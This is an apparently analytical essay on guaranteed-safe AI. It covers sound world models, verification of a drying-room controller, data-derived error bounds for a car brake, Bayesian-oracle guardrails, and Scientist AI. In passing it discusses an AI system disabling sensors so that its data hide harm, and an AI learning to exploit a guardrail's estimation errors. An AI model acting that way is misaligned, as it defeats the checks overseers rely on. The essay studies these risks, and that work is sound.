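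The drying room example supports Ammann's point. The proof works from any starting temperature up to 50 °C, so the engineer needs to know only that the room starts no hotter than that. The controller can also allow for an inaccurate thermometer. If readings may be off by up to half a degree in either direction, a reading of 45.5 °C or less means the true temperature is at most 46 °C, so the controller should heat only at those readings.

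The reply depends on the difference between accuracy and precision. "Between 30 and 50 °C" is imprecise but probably accurate, whereas "41.37 °C" is precise and almost certainly wrong. A safety proof needs accuracy. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point in another footnote and add that a world model doesn't have to predict every property of the world.

Dickson's demand is more reasonable for systems in which small differences grow. If the uncertainty about a temperature doubled every minute, an error of a hundredth of a degree would exceed ten degrees after ten minutes, and the set of possible outcomes would soon be too large to be useful. This doesn't happen in the drying room, because the controller responds to each new reading. Ammann accepts the limitation and recommends the approach for domains that scientists understand well and where chaotic dynamics don't dominate.

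Another difficulty remains even where differences stay small. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a perfect model of physics couldn't settle whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because the answer depends on facts about human cells that physics alone doesn't supply. Those facts have to come from observation. The engineer doesn't need complete measurements, but she does need to set a limit on everything that could matter, and she can't do that for something she hasn't thought of. The reply therefore replaces Dickson's demand for complete data with a demand for a complete list of what could matter. That demand is much easier to meet, but the list can still miss something, as it missed the window in the earlier example.

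### The open door

Suppose the drying room has a door to a hot boiler room. When the door is open and the heater is off, the temperature rises by 0.5 degrees a minute instead of falling. A room at 50 °C then rises to 50.5 °C and breaks the limit. The proof contains no mistake, but the model is not a sound over-approximation of this room.

The obvious fix is to widen the model so that, with the heater off, the temperature may do anything from falling by 3 degrees to rising by 0.5. This covers the door, but no controller can now guarantee that the temperature will stay within the limit forever. Whether the heater is on or off, the model allows the temperature to rise by at least half a degree at every step, indefinitely. The verifier therefore has to reject every policy, including never heating at all.

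A weaker guarantee still holds. If the room starts at 46 °C and the heater stays off, the temperature rises by at most half a degree per step, so the room stays within the limit for eight steps. On the ninth, it may reach 50.5 °C.

Guarantees for a limited time can be valuable. Ammann quotes a proposal from the position paper to run an AI system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier has approved another period. This is a fair answer to Dickson's complaint that guarantees might hold only briefly, provided that a safe mode exists. The widened model of the drying room has no safe mode, because the room may go on warming with everything switched off unless somebody shuts the door.

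The engineer can also find out more about the door. Suppose it has a mechanism that never lets it stay open for more than four steps in a row, and then keeps it shut for at least four. If the room starts at 48 °C or less, a controller that heats only at or below 44 °C will keep the room within the limit forever. Heating brings the room to 48 °C at most, an open door then adds at most two degrees, and the room has time to lose them before the door can reopen. This restores the permanent guarantee and requires lowering the heating threshold by only two degrees, but the proof now also depends on the door mechanism working.

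Widening a model thus makes it more likely to be sound but weakens its guarantees, and widening it far enough makes them vacuous. Engineers notice when a model is too wide, because no useful policy passes the check. They get no such warning when it is too narrow, since the proofs go through more easily and the controller looks better than it is. A developer keen to get a system approved therefore has some incentive to omit the door from the model, and no proof within that model will reveal the omission.

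### Measuring how wide the set must be

Evidence that a model is wide enough has to come from outside the proof. One source is a lower-level theory that people already trust. Deriving the model from the basic laws of physics would be the most thorough approach, but Dalrymple and colleagues call it very ambitious and expect it to require immense computation. For most machines, engineers have to rely on measurements.

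A safety proof needs a limit on a model's worst error, so good average predictions are not enough. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, and the developers approximated it with three extra springs. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, since misjudging an occasional odd bounce only loses a point, but it has no certified limit on its error.

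Control engineers have methods for obtaining such limits from data. In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) applied one to a car brake on a test bench. The braking force depends on the friction between pad and disc, which changes with heat, water and corrosion. A conventional model predicts one curve for pressure and one for braking torque, and no single model of that type fitted all conditions well. The researchers counted 96 separate models that would be needed for even a coarse division of the conditions.

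They recorded eight stops from 100 km/h, under conditions that included a wet disc and a corroded one. They then took a conventional model and added an unknown disturbance at six places in its equations. An optimisation program found the smallest ranges for these disturbances that let the model account for every measurement from six of the stops. The model now gives a band of possible values at each moment instead of a single curve. Computing such bands is called reachability analysis. If the band never touches the unsafe region and the real brake stays inside the band, the brake is safe, by the same reasoning as in the drying room.

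The band also enclosed the two stops that the researchers had held back. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because both stops used a dry disc and the other six included their temperature conditions. All eight stops used the same disc, pads and target pressure, so they provide little evidence about gentler braking. The researchers say that eight tests are enough only to demonstrate the method.

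They also give a formula for how much the tests establish. If the optimisation sets p ranges using n tests, the expected probability that a new test stays inside the band is at least

1 − p / (n + 1)

With six ranges and six tests this is 1/7, or about 14%. The true figure may be much higher, but these tests can't show this. To reach 99% with six ranges, the researchers would need 599 tests. Even then, the formula applies only if the new test is exchangeable with the old ones, which roughly means it comes from the same pool of situations.

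The next experiment produced a real counterpart to the open door. The researchers doubled the gain of the brake's pressure controller, which sets how strongly it reacts to deviations, and recorded a ninth stop. The pressure built up faster than before and left the old band between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds into the recording. Changing one number in the software had made the model unsound, and the researchers needed a new measurement to discover this. After they included the ninth stop, one of the disturbance ranges grew from 0.27 to 0.73, and the band covered the new behaviour.

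This matters for guaranteed safe AI because a capable AI system might every day propose new ways of controlling a machine. Each proposal could push the machine into behaviour that nobody had measured when they decided what range of behaviour the model should allow.

Lützow and colleagues also suggest widening the ranges by a margin based on engineering judgement when a design has changed and no new measurements exist yet. They point out that the result carries no statistical guarantee. Such margins are sensible and engineers have long used them, but an engineer can only choose a margin for a change she knows about.

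### Large systems and limited data

Engineers can't test a whole power grid on a bench, so the approach also needs a way to combine models of parts. Lützow and colleagues prove that if each part's model covers everything the part can do, the combined model covers everything the whole can do, whether the parts are in sequence, side by side or in a feedback loop. If a system has five parts and each comes in four variants, engineers can study 20 variants separately instead of 1,024 complete systems.

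The theorem is probably the most important part of the brake study for the wider dispute, because it lets soundness scale to larger systems. However, when the researchers joined separate models of the brake's hydraulics and friction, the band for the braking torque was wider than the band from a model they had fitted to the whole brake. In a system with hundreds of parts, this extra width might add up until the guarantee is vacuous. The theorem also assumes that the parts affect each other only through the connections in the diagram. If heat from the disc changed how the hydraulic fluid behaves, and the diagram had no connection for this, the combined model could be unsound even if the model of every part were sound.

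The amount of data is the other constraint. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff state that finite data cannot certify the exact conditions, because these refer to every situation in which the system might operate. Finite data can support only a claim about most situations. For a pendulum model with five ranges to set, 500 recorded runs give more than 99.9999% confidence that the model covers at least 95% of new runs. Raising the coverage to 98% at the same confidence takes about 1,160 runs. In simulations, the real coverage fell below the calculated level in only 5 of 2,400 trials, while the theory allows 24.

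More complicated machines need more data. For an industrial robot with six joints, the most straightforward set-up would have had at least 24 ranges, too many for a useful guarantee from a few tests. The researchers reduced this to 7 or 13, depending on the condition, partly by assuming that the measurements of the robot's starting position were accurate. So a shortage of data can lead engineers to make more assumptions, which is where the critics expect mistakes.

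These results are good evidence that the statistics work when their conditions hold. One condition is that new cases come from the same source as the recorded ones. If engineers design the tests, the stated coverage applies to cases they would have designed, which may differ from what happens in use. If the sensors are noisy, it applies to the readings and not to the true values. And a model that covers 98% of cases isn't strictly sound, since a sound model covers all of them. An AI system searching hard for an effective plan might well find one that leads to a case in the other 2%.

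### Whether useful models exist where they matter

Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that sound models can avoid being vacuous, for reasons that go beyond a shortage of data. In the talk on formal verification, Hatfield-Dodds says that reality is partly unknown as well as complicated. If so, even the most careful engineers can't write the complete list that soundness requires in some domains.

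Hatfield-Dodds, who had turned down an offer to co-author the position paper, raises a more specific challenge in a comment on *Provably Safe AI* (2024), a list of proposed projects by Goldhaber and Omohundro, two of the position paper's authors. Safety, Hatfield-Dodds writes, is a property of a whole system, including its social surroundings. The exercise proposed there is to write a world model and a safety specification for a biology laboratory that block unsafe outcomes without blocking the research of the biologist Kevin Esvelt. This is the trade-off from the drying room in a much harder setting. If the model includes every way an experiment could go wrong, legitimate experiments may fail the check along with dangerous ones.

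The brake study gives some support to both sides. It shows that engineers can build models of real machines that allow for a lot of variation and still make informative predictions, so "risible" is too strong as a general verdict. But the study covered one brake in a laboratory, the tests guaranteed little, and one software change invalidated the model. A biology laboratory or a company is unlikely to be easier to model.

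The two sides agree on some things. In the comment on the project list, Hatfield-Dodds strongly supports the research as one part of a diverse portfolio, and Ammann proposes the approach for electrical grids and supply chains but not for chatbots. However, Hatfield-Dodds's verdict on sound models makes no exception for grids or supply chains, so they disagree even about the domains Ammann considers suitable.

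A demonstration could settle part of this. It would be convincing only if the developers fixed the model in advance and outsiders then searched for real behaviour that the model doesn't allow and found none. The verified controller would also have to do something useful, or the guarantee might be vacuous. *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), the plan for a research programme at ARIA, a British government funding agency, promises a proof of concept in at least one narrow domain. That would test Hatfield-Dodds's claim if the domain included people or other things that engineers didn't design. Another success with a well-understood machine would add little to what control engineers have already shown.

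Goldhaber and Omohundro's list includes a smaller test, a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. The lock is simple, but it is hard to model everything a person with tools might do through the keyhole. The model must include every method of picking without allowing so much that no lock could pass. Hatfield-Dodds called the proposal a "beautifully compact crux" and offered to bet up to $10,000, at odds of up to ten to one, that nobody would attempt it or that the attempt would fail. The proposed date for settling the bet was the end of 2026. A lock that withstood expert attack would be a success for the proponents, though a laboratory would still be far harder to model. If a serious attempt failed, it would be hard to argue that the method is ready for a power grid.

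## Uncertainty about which model is right

Dalrymple and colleagues allow an engineer who can't decide between two models of a room to keep both instead of merging them into one broader model. She can check a plan against each and update her confidence in them as she takes measurements. Unlike a fixed range of possibilities, this lets her become less cautious as evidence arrives.

In his February 2024 blog post *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio argued for keeping every explanation that the data do not contradict. A method that keeps only the best-fitting model discards the second-best model, even if that one fits almost as well and predicts a disaster.

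### One plan, three models

Suppose an AI system proposes a hotter overnight schedule for the timber-drying room, and the harm to avoid is a fire. The engineers don't know whether the air vent is clear, clogged with dust, or stuck shut, so they keep a model for each case.

| Model | Weight | Probability of fire | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear vent | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Clogged vent | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 |
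| Stuck vent | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.0050 |

The weights measure how plausible each model is given the data. Bayes' theorem updates them by multiplying each model's earlier weight (its prior) by the probability of the new data under that model, then rescaling the weights to sum to 1. The new weights are the posterior.

Adding up the last column gives the average over the posterior, 0.0077. The worst case over all three models is 0.5. A compromise is to take the worst case only among models with at least 5% of the weight, which gives 0.02.

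If the permitted risk is 1% a night, the schedule passes on the average estimate but fails on the estimates of 2% and 50%. At a limit of 5%, it fails only on the full worst case of 50%. It would pass on that estimate only if people accepted an even chance of fire, so using the full worst case means a single far-fetched model can rule out almost anything.

The average is appropriate for someone who trusts the weights, but it depends heavily on the smallest one. About two thirds of the 0.0077 comes from the stuck-vent model. If that model's weight were 3% instead of 1%, with the difference taken from the clear-vent model, the average would more than double to about 0.018. If an engineer checked the vent and found that it was not stuck, the average would fall to 0.0027.

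The 5% cut-off has a different weakness, because it drops the model that contributes most of the risk, and its "worst case" can therefore be lower than the average. If the stuck-vent model had a weight of 4%, again at the expense of the clear-vent model, the average would be 0.023, but the worst case above the cut-off would still be 0.02.

Data can settle much of this uncertainty. If the vent stays in the same condition and the engineers run the schedule ten times without a fire, the weight of the stuck-vent model falls to about 1 in 100,000, and the average falls to 0.0025. If there were a fire on the first night, that model's weight would be 65%. But the engineers gather this evidence by running a schedule that might burn the building down.

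Suppose the vent is clear, but somebody has propped open the door to the boiler room, and the real probability of fire is 0.9. All three numbers are too low to bound the real risk. More data would not correct this. After a few fires, nearly all the weight would be on the stuck-vent model, which still gives only 0.5, and the engineers would try to unblock the vent even though it is already clear.

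### Sets of probabilities

The engineers probably can't defend a weight of exactly 0.01. Imprecise probability lets them use a set of probability distributions instead of one. Suppose they can say only that the stuck-vent model has between 0.5% and 5% of the weight, and the clear-vent model has the rest. The average then lies between 0.0052 and 0.0277. A cautious verifier uses the upper end, so the schedule now fails the 1% limit that it passed before.

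Averaging and taking the worst case are the two extremes of this method. A set containing only the original weights gives 0.0077 again. A set containing every possible weighting gives 0.5, because one of them puts all the weight on the stuck-vent model.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls for world models that include both Bayesian uncertainty, which assigns probabilities to the ways events might go, and nondeterminism, which leaves open which of several probability distributions is correct. Ammann names imprecise probability and infra-Bayesian probability as ways to include nondeterminism. ARIA's programme is funding a modelling language that can express both kinds of uncertainty.

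Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision-making in which each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. A hypothesis can therefore describe part of the world and leave the rest open, and an agent judges an action by the worst result that the hypothesis allows. Ordinary Bayesian guarantees usually assume that one of the candidate distributions is exactly right, whereas infra-Bayesian guarantees require only that one of the sets contain the right distribution. For example, a hypothesis could be "The vent is clear, and the door may be open or shut", so the engineers wouldn't have to guess how often people open the door.

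This is an improvement, because a partial description of a room is much more likely to be true than a complete one. But somebody still has to think of the door, or of a description loose enough to include it. Ammann mentions the theory only in passing and gives no example of a guarantee obtained with it.

### The Bayesian oracle

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) give the most developed mathematical result on this question in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. A majority vote may go wrong, since the correct member may be in the minority. The most worried member's estimate of the risk of harm is safe to use, because it can't be lower than the correct member's.

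Some theories are more plausible than others, so the paper looks for one that is both plausible and cautious. Its simplest result covers data drawn independently from one fixed process. If the true theory is on the list and has a prior weight above zero, its posterior weight tends to 1 as data accumulate. The paper picks the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and probability of harm. Once there is enough data, the probability of harm under that theory is at least as high as under the true theory.

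In the drying room, the largest product is 0.005, so the rule picks the stuck-vent model and reports a risk of 0.5. However, the guarantee holds only "from some point onward", and as with other asymptotic guarantees, the engineers can't tell whether they have reached that point tonight.

The second result avoids this problem and doesn't need independent data. It matters more for AI systems, whose actions change what they observe next. The engineer chooses a cut-off α and draws up a shortlist. She ranks the theories by their current weight, and keeps a theory if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. Let δ be the chance of error that she will tolerate. If

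α < δ × (prior weight of the true theory)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at all times and for every action:

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm on the shortlist

The proof limits how far false theories can gain on the true one when the data happen to favour them. The probability that the true theory's weight ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. A low enough cut-off therefore keeps the true theory on the shortlist with high probability, and when it does, the highest estimate from the shortlisted theories can't be lower than the true theory's.

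Suppose the three models of the vent started with equal weights of 1/3, and the data then changed the weights to 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the cut-off α must be below 1/60, or about 0.017. With α just below that, the stuck-vent model drops off the shortlist and the bound is 0.02. For 99% confidence, α must be below 1/300, so the stuck-vent model stays on the shortlist and the bound rises to 0.5. The 5% cut-off used earlier gives only about 85% confidence.

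The more theories there are, the lower the cut-off for ignoring one must be. If a million theories start with equal weights, 95% confidence requires a cut-off below 1 in 20 million. Data can push most false theories below that because they predict it badly, but data from other actions can't remove a theory that differs from the true one only about an action nobody has tried. If that theory predicts that the action would cause a disaster, the guardrail (the component that blocks risky actions) will forbid it indefinitely.

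Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list this overcaution first among their open problems, and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour to the system. Another open problem is that exact posteriors are usually too hard to compute, so a neural network would have to estimate them, and the theorem does not cover the network's errors. An AI system that proposes actions might learn to find those errors.

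The paper also addresses the difference between harm and recorded harm. As long as the sensors work, a theory about when harm occurs and a theory about when the sensors record it fit the data equally well, so no evidence can separate them. If an AI system disabled the sensors, the later data would favour the theory about recordings, according to which nothing bad had happened. With a low enough cut-off, both theories very probably stay on the shortlist until the first tampering attempt. The guardrail can then block that attempt before any misleading data exist, provided the true theory counts tampering as harm.

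### The exploding bandit

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested their guardrails in a small simulation of a "bandit", a game in which a player repeatedly chooses among levers with unknown rewards. There were ten levers, each described by a random list of ten zeros and ones. A hidden list of the same kind determined each lever's average reward, so there were 2^10 = 1,024 possible theories, all with equal priors. Each reward also contained random noise. The game lasted at most 25 turns, but if a reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the game ended.

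The explosion represents a conflict between profit and safety, because the levers with the highest rewards are also the most likely to explode. A guardrail blocked any lever whose estimated probability of explosion was above a limit. The researchers compared guardrails based on their two theorems with one that averaged over the posterior and one that used the true theory, which would normally be unknown. They ran 10,000 games for each setting.

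With strict limits, the cheating guardrail had almost no explosions and the averaging guardrail had none. With looser limits, the averaging guardrail failed often, and it generally earned less than the cheating one. Even perfect knowledge did not help much at a limit of 10% per turn, because taking a 10% risk on each of 25 turns gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

The shortlist guardrail's performance depended strongly on its cut-off, α. With α near 1, it rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. With α near 0, it blocked almost everything, so the player was safe but earned little. At values in between, it did about as well as simple averaging, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. The guardrail based on the theorem for independent data was about as conservative as a shortlist with a very low α.

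These results are less encouraging than the theorem. The true theory has a prior of 1/1,024 in this game, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless α is below about 0.001. At larger cut-offs, the bound still held much more often than the theorem guarantees. But for levers with a true explosion probability of 50%, the estimate was usually too low at large cut-offs. The bound held so often overall because of the less dangerous levers, where mistakes matter less.

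The experiment also did not address the main dispute, because the hidden list was always one of the 1,024 candidates. It shows how much can be lost by being cautious when the correct list is among the candidates, in a world with ten levers and one kind of harm.

### When the truth is not on the list

An appendix to the same paper shows what can happen if it isn't. Suppose one theory gives a coin a 70% chance of landing heads and the other gives it 30%, while the coin is really fair. After 100 flips with 55 heads, an ordinary result for a fair coin, the 70% theory is almost 4,800 times as plausible as its rival. Later flips will eventually reverse this, and the weights will keep swinging forever between near-certainty in one false theory and near-certainty in the other.

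If heads means harm, the average will sometimes be close to 0.3 when the true risk is 0.5. But the worst case over both theories is always 0.7, which is a correct upper limit even though neither theory is true. A set of theories can therefore be useful without containing the true one, provided it includes a theory with at least as high a risk. The shortlist from the theorem doesn't guarantee this, because it drops the 70% theory whenever the data count against it.

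An unsigned forum note, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, argues that the theorem is close to circular, because confirming that the true theory is among the candidates requires confirming that the system's world model is adequate, which was the original safety problem. The note adds that if the assumption fails, there is no approximately correct bound to fall back on.

The charge of circularity is fair for an AI system that acts in the world at large, but less so for a machine on a test bench, where engineers can look for behaviour that none of their models allows. The claim about the fallback is right for the bound itself, though with independent data the weights still concentrate on the theories whose predictions come closest to the truth. But a theory can predict ordinary nights very well and still be badly wrong about fires.

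### Scientist AI

Bengio has since made this kind of reasoning part of a larger proposal, Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Scientist AI would predict and explain events without pursuing goals of its own. In a non-technical overview, *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide agency into intelligence, the means to act and the pursuit of goals. They want to develop intelligence while limiting the other two.

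*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) followed with a formal safety case for a system whose training pushes it towards the Bayesian posterior over statements in ordinary language. The training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so the system learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. A guardrail withholds an answer if the system estimates that releasing it would raise the probability of a specified harm too much.

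The central theorem bounds the probability that training produces a *dangerous* predictor, meaning one whose answers would raise the odds of the harm above a set limit even with the guardrail in place. The researchers group predictors by their distance from the posterior and prove that this probability is at most C × R. Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share.

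They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In one illustration, a chatbot can harm 100 users only if the guardrail misjudges 100 critical turns in each user's conversations. If a predictor had a 1% chance of each error and the errors were independent, the probability of making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They stress that the figures are illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. They concede that nobody can directly compute R or C in practice.

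This theorem addresses a different worry from the 2024 one. The Bayesian-oracle paper takes the posterior as given and compares it with the truth, whereas the safety case compares a trained system with the posterior and also uses the posterior to measure danger. In the drying room, a system that reported a fire risk of 0.0077 would be perfectly honest by this standard even if the boiler-room door were open. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't settle whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement from LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio helps to lead, calls the result a formal case resting on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee".

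The approach also still assumes that the truth is among the candidates, since it formally requires at least one causal model in the system's class to be correct. This assumption is much easier to defend here than for a list of three, because the models may use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length. The researchers argue that this is enough to express every known scientific theory, and the class would certainly include models with a boiler-room door.

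A larger class makes it easier to believe that the true model is included, but it also makes each model's prior smaller, so the guarantee is harder to use. The safety case uses a prior that falls exponentially with the length of a model's description. If each extra bit halves the weight, a true model that needs 100 bits has a prior of about 1 in 10^30. To apply the 2024 theorem, an engineer would have to keep on the shortlist every theory with more than a tiny fraction of that weight.

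*AI and World Models* (2026) applies the idea to engineering, proposing an "Engineer AI" that would prove a device safe when designing it, instead of assessing the risk anew at each use. Conventional software would check the proofs, but they would also depend on a world model, so the question of what the candidate models leave out would arise at the design stage.

### Dietterich's objection

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes the main objection from Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University: "Safety in an open world cannot be proved". An open world can produce kinds of situations that nobody has listed. Proving safety there would require perfectly quantifying epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty due to lack of knowledge), which Dietterich considers impossible.

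Epistemic uncertainty differs from ordinary chance because engineers can measure how often a known type of switch sticks, but can't measure in the same way how often something will happen that their model leaves out. A system can try to detect novelty, but this works only if its representation of the world makes new things look different from familiar ones. Dietterich doubts that anyone can guarantee this for things nobody has seen.

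*Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, makes a similar distinction. Engineers who train a self-driving car in San Francisco for use in Boston can prepare for the difference in weather, but they usually can't predict which unexpected situations the car will meet.

Ammann treats Dietterich's comment as an objection to safety specifications. He replies that a specification need only list states to avoid, and that a backup controller can take over when the main one is about to take the system out of the region from which it can recover. These measures are sensible, but Dietterich's point concerns causes missing from the world model.

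An upper limit on risk can be correct without being exact, so the objection is too strict if taken literally. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) gives the precise condition for this in systems that learn while operating. Its method predicts a set of possible next states for each action, and its main proofs assume that the real next state is in the set. But the system also stays safe when this assumption fails, as long as the worst state in the set is always at least as dangerous as the real one.

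It is enough to overestimate one's own ignorance, without knowing its exact extent. Dietterich could answer that nobody can know whether an estimate is high enough without knowing something about what is missing. This weaker version of the objection is correct, and any reply has to explain where that knowledge comes from.

### Wider sets, reserves and unknown parts

One way to get a valid limit is to widen the set of models. The engineers could add a fourth model in which ventilation has failed completely and the heater runs at full power, with a 95% chance of fire. This model is wrong about the cause, but its estimate is above the true 90%, so the worst case over all four models is a valid limit. This works for worst-case reasoning but not for averaging. With 1% of the weight, the fourth model would more than double the average, but only to about 1.7%, far below the true 90%. A worst case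 of 95% also has the drawback of blocking the schedule even on nights when the door is shut.

Another possibility is to keep a reserve of probability for causes that no model includes. Suppose the engineers set aside a probability ε for "something else", and assume that it always leads to a fire. The total risk is then at most

(1 − ε) × 0.0077 + ε

A reserve of 1% raises the figure to about 1.8%. The reserve can be at most about 0.23% if the figure is to stay within a limit of 1%.

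This arithmetic is sound if ε is at least as large as the probability that the truth lies outside the list. But Bayes' theorem can't supply ε, because "something else" makes no predictions, so data can't raise or lower its weight. The engineers could estimate ε from how often past models of similar rooms missed something, if they believe that this room resembles the earlier ones. The total can never be lower than the reserve, so a promise that the risk of catastrophe is below one in a million requires a reserve below one in a million. It is hard to see what record could justify such confidence about a new kind of AI system.

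The remaining reply is to treat the unknown part as nondeterministic. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for people, among other complex systems. The model gives a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the plan has to pass verification for all of them. As with the heater's ranges, no one has to assign probabilities, but the guarantee holds only if the real behaviour is in the set.

This works best when engineers describe an unknown cause by its effects. They may be unable to list everything that could heat the drying room, but they may know the most heat that the walls and openings can let in per minute. If a cooling unit can always remove more than that, the guarantee covers the door, the sun and outside heat sources nobody has thought of. The guarantee depends on a physical limit that other people can measure, so nobody has to guess how complete the list is.

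This reply has the most mathematical support of the three, because its proof needs neither prior weights nor the true theory. The proof does need a limit on every way the unknown part can affect the system. A limit on heat through the walls, for example, does not cover a person switching off the cooling unit. Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, treats safety in open worlds as a matter of control and continual redesign, in which engineers look for anomalies and near misses. A near miss can reveal an effect that the model did not limit, but only once the system is running.

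## From model error to a bound on real failures

A model that is sometimes wrong can still support a guarantee about the real world, provided that somebody can limit how often it is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give the simplest version of this argument in a footnote. Suppose a world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a policy provably meets its specification in the model for n steps. The policy should then meet the specification in the real world with probability at least

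(1 − ε)^n

This formula directly addresses the objection that proofs concern only models, because its conclusion is about the world. The dispute is then about what value of ε anyone can justify.

### Following the model and the world side by side

The footnote gives no proof, but *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) proves the main step for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error and often plans with an imperfect model.

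Suppose the real timber-drying room and its model start at the same temperature under the same controller. With the heater off, the temperature in the model falls by one degree with probability 90% and stays the same with probability 10%. In the real room, it falls by one degree with probability 88%, stays the same with probability 11%, and rises with probability 1%. The smaller of the two probabilities for each outcome is 88%, 10% and 0% respectively, and their sum, 98%, is the overlap between model and world. We can draw random outcomes for both rooms so that each follows its own probabilities and the two agree 98% of the time, which leaves a 2% chance of disagreement, called ε.

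If the overlap is at least 1 − ε in every state, the rooms agree through n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. As long as they agree, the real room follows a history that the model allows, and the proof covers all such histories. The proof no longer applies once the rooms differ, so the bound counts every disagreement as a failure.

The limit on ε has to hold regardless of what happened at earlier steps. Suppose a model is certain to be wrong at exactly one of ten steps, with each step equally likely. Before the first step, the probability of an error at any given step is 10%, so the formula would give a 35% chance of no error, although the true chance is zero. The condition fails because after nine correct steps, an error at the tenth is certain.

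A cruder method adds up the errors and bounds the risk at n × ε. With ε = 0.0001 and 10,000 steps, this gives 100%, which rules nothing out, whereas the product formula gives 63%. Lobel and Parr point out that adding the errors can count more misplaced probability than exists. For short periods the two methods hardly differ (10% and 9.5% for 1,000 steps).

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, had already proved that the probability of any property of the first n steps differs between two such systems by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^n. (Alessandro Abate later co-wrote the position paper.) They also proved that the bound is tight. For example, if the real room has a probability ε of catching fire at each step and the model leaves fire out, the formula gives exactly the probability of a fire within the first n steps. Nobody can therefore improve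 on the bound without knowing more about the errors than their size. Bian and Abate also show that under a laxer definition of ε from the literature, the error in the probability of reaching some state can go to 1 within two steps, however small ε is.

Their result also covers a policy that is only probably safe in the model. If the real room fails, then either it has parted from the model, or it still agrees with the model and the model's room has failed as well. Adding the two probabilities gives

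real failure probability ≤ model failure probability + 1 − (1 − ε)^n

In the example of the heater switch that might stick, the bound was 1.44% for a day of 1,440 one-minute steps. If the model is also wrong with probability ε = 0.0001 per step, the bound on real failures rises to about 15%. If ε is 0.000001, the bound is about 1.6%.

### How small the error has to be

The table gives the guaranteed probability of safety for a policy that never fails in the model. The last column shows how many independent trials without a model error are needed to support each value of ε with 95% confidence.

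| ε per step | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | Error-free trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 90% | 37% | 30,000 |
| 0.00001 | 99% | 90% | 300,000 |
| 0.000001 | 99.9% | 99% | 3 million |

Ten thousand steps take about a week for a controller that acts once a minute, and less than six minutes for a robot arm that acts 30 times a second.

The number of trials is about three divided by ε, just as 1,000 days without overheating supported a daily risk below 0.3%. The same arithmetic is a problem for makers of autonomous cars. *Certified Control* (2021) reports that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is below the human rate of about one in 100 million miles. At the time, Waymo, one of the leading companies, claimed to have driven 20 million miles.

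For a 99% guarantee, then, engineers need about 300 times as many error-free trials as the deployment has steps. For a 10,000-step deployment, that is 3 million trials. With the same number of steps, they could run the complete policy 300 times and, if no run failed, claim 99% safety at the same confidence without any model. The model saves testing only if its ε also holds for untried policies, or if evidence other than trials supports ε. Testing the model can also be safer, because its errors can show up in harmless steps, whereas a direct test reveals an unsafe policy by letting it fail.

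The requirement is much harder to meet for the catastrophes that motivate the programme. Limiting the risk to one in a million over 10,000 steps requires an ε of one in 10 billion, and about 30 billion error-free trials.

### Where a value for ε could come from

Counting error-free trials works only if a single observation can contradict the model, as when a temperature falls outside the range the model allows. A model that gives probabilities is much harder to check. Estimating a fair coin's chance of landing heads with a standard error of one in a million takes 250 billion flips. Suppose an observer watches one run of 1,000 steps and guesses whether the model or the world produced it. If ε is 0.0001, a theorem from Bian and Abate implies that no observer can be right more than 55% of the time. A difference that small is unlikely to matter within 1,000 steps, so a run of that length is also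 unlikely to reveal it.

Learning theory offers another route. Its theorems put an upper bound on how often a model fitted to past data will be wrong on new data, but most of them assume that the new data come from the same source as the old. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that a rigorous theory of how neural networks generalise might one day allow principled extrapolation from a limited set of tests to a broader domain. Until such a theory exists, learning theory can't justify an ε for situations unlike the tests.

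The remaining option is expert judgement, which engineers can combine with trials. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that gaining confidence in very low failure rates may take an infeasible amount of driving. It proposes starting from prior confidence in simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car, because conventional methods can verify those. Road tests then add to that confidence. In the conservative version of this method, an engineer states only the beliefs she can defend, and the calculation uses the worst case for everything else.

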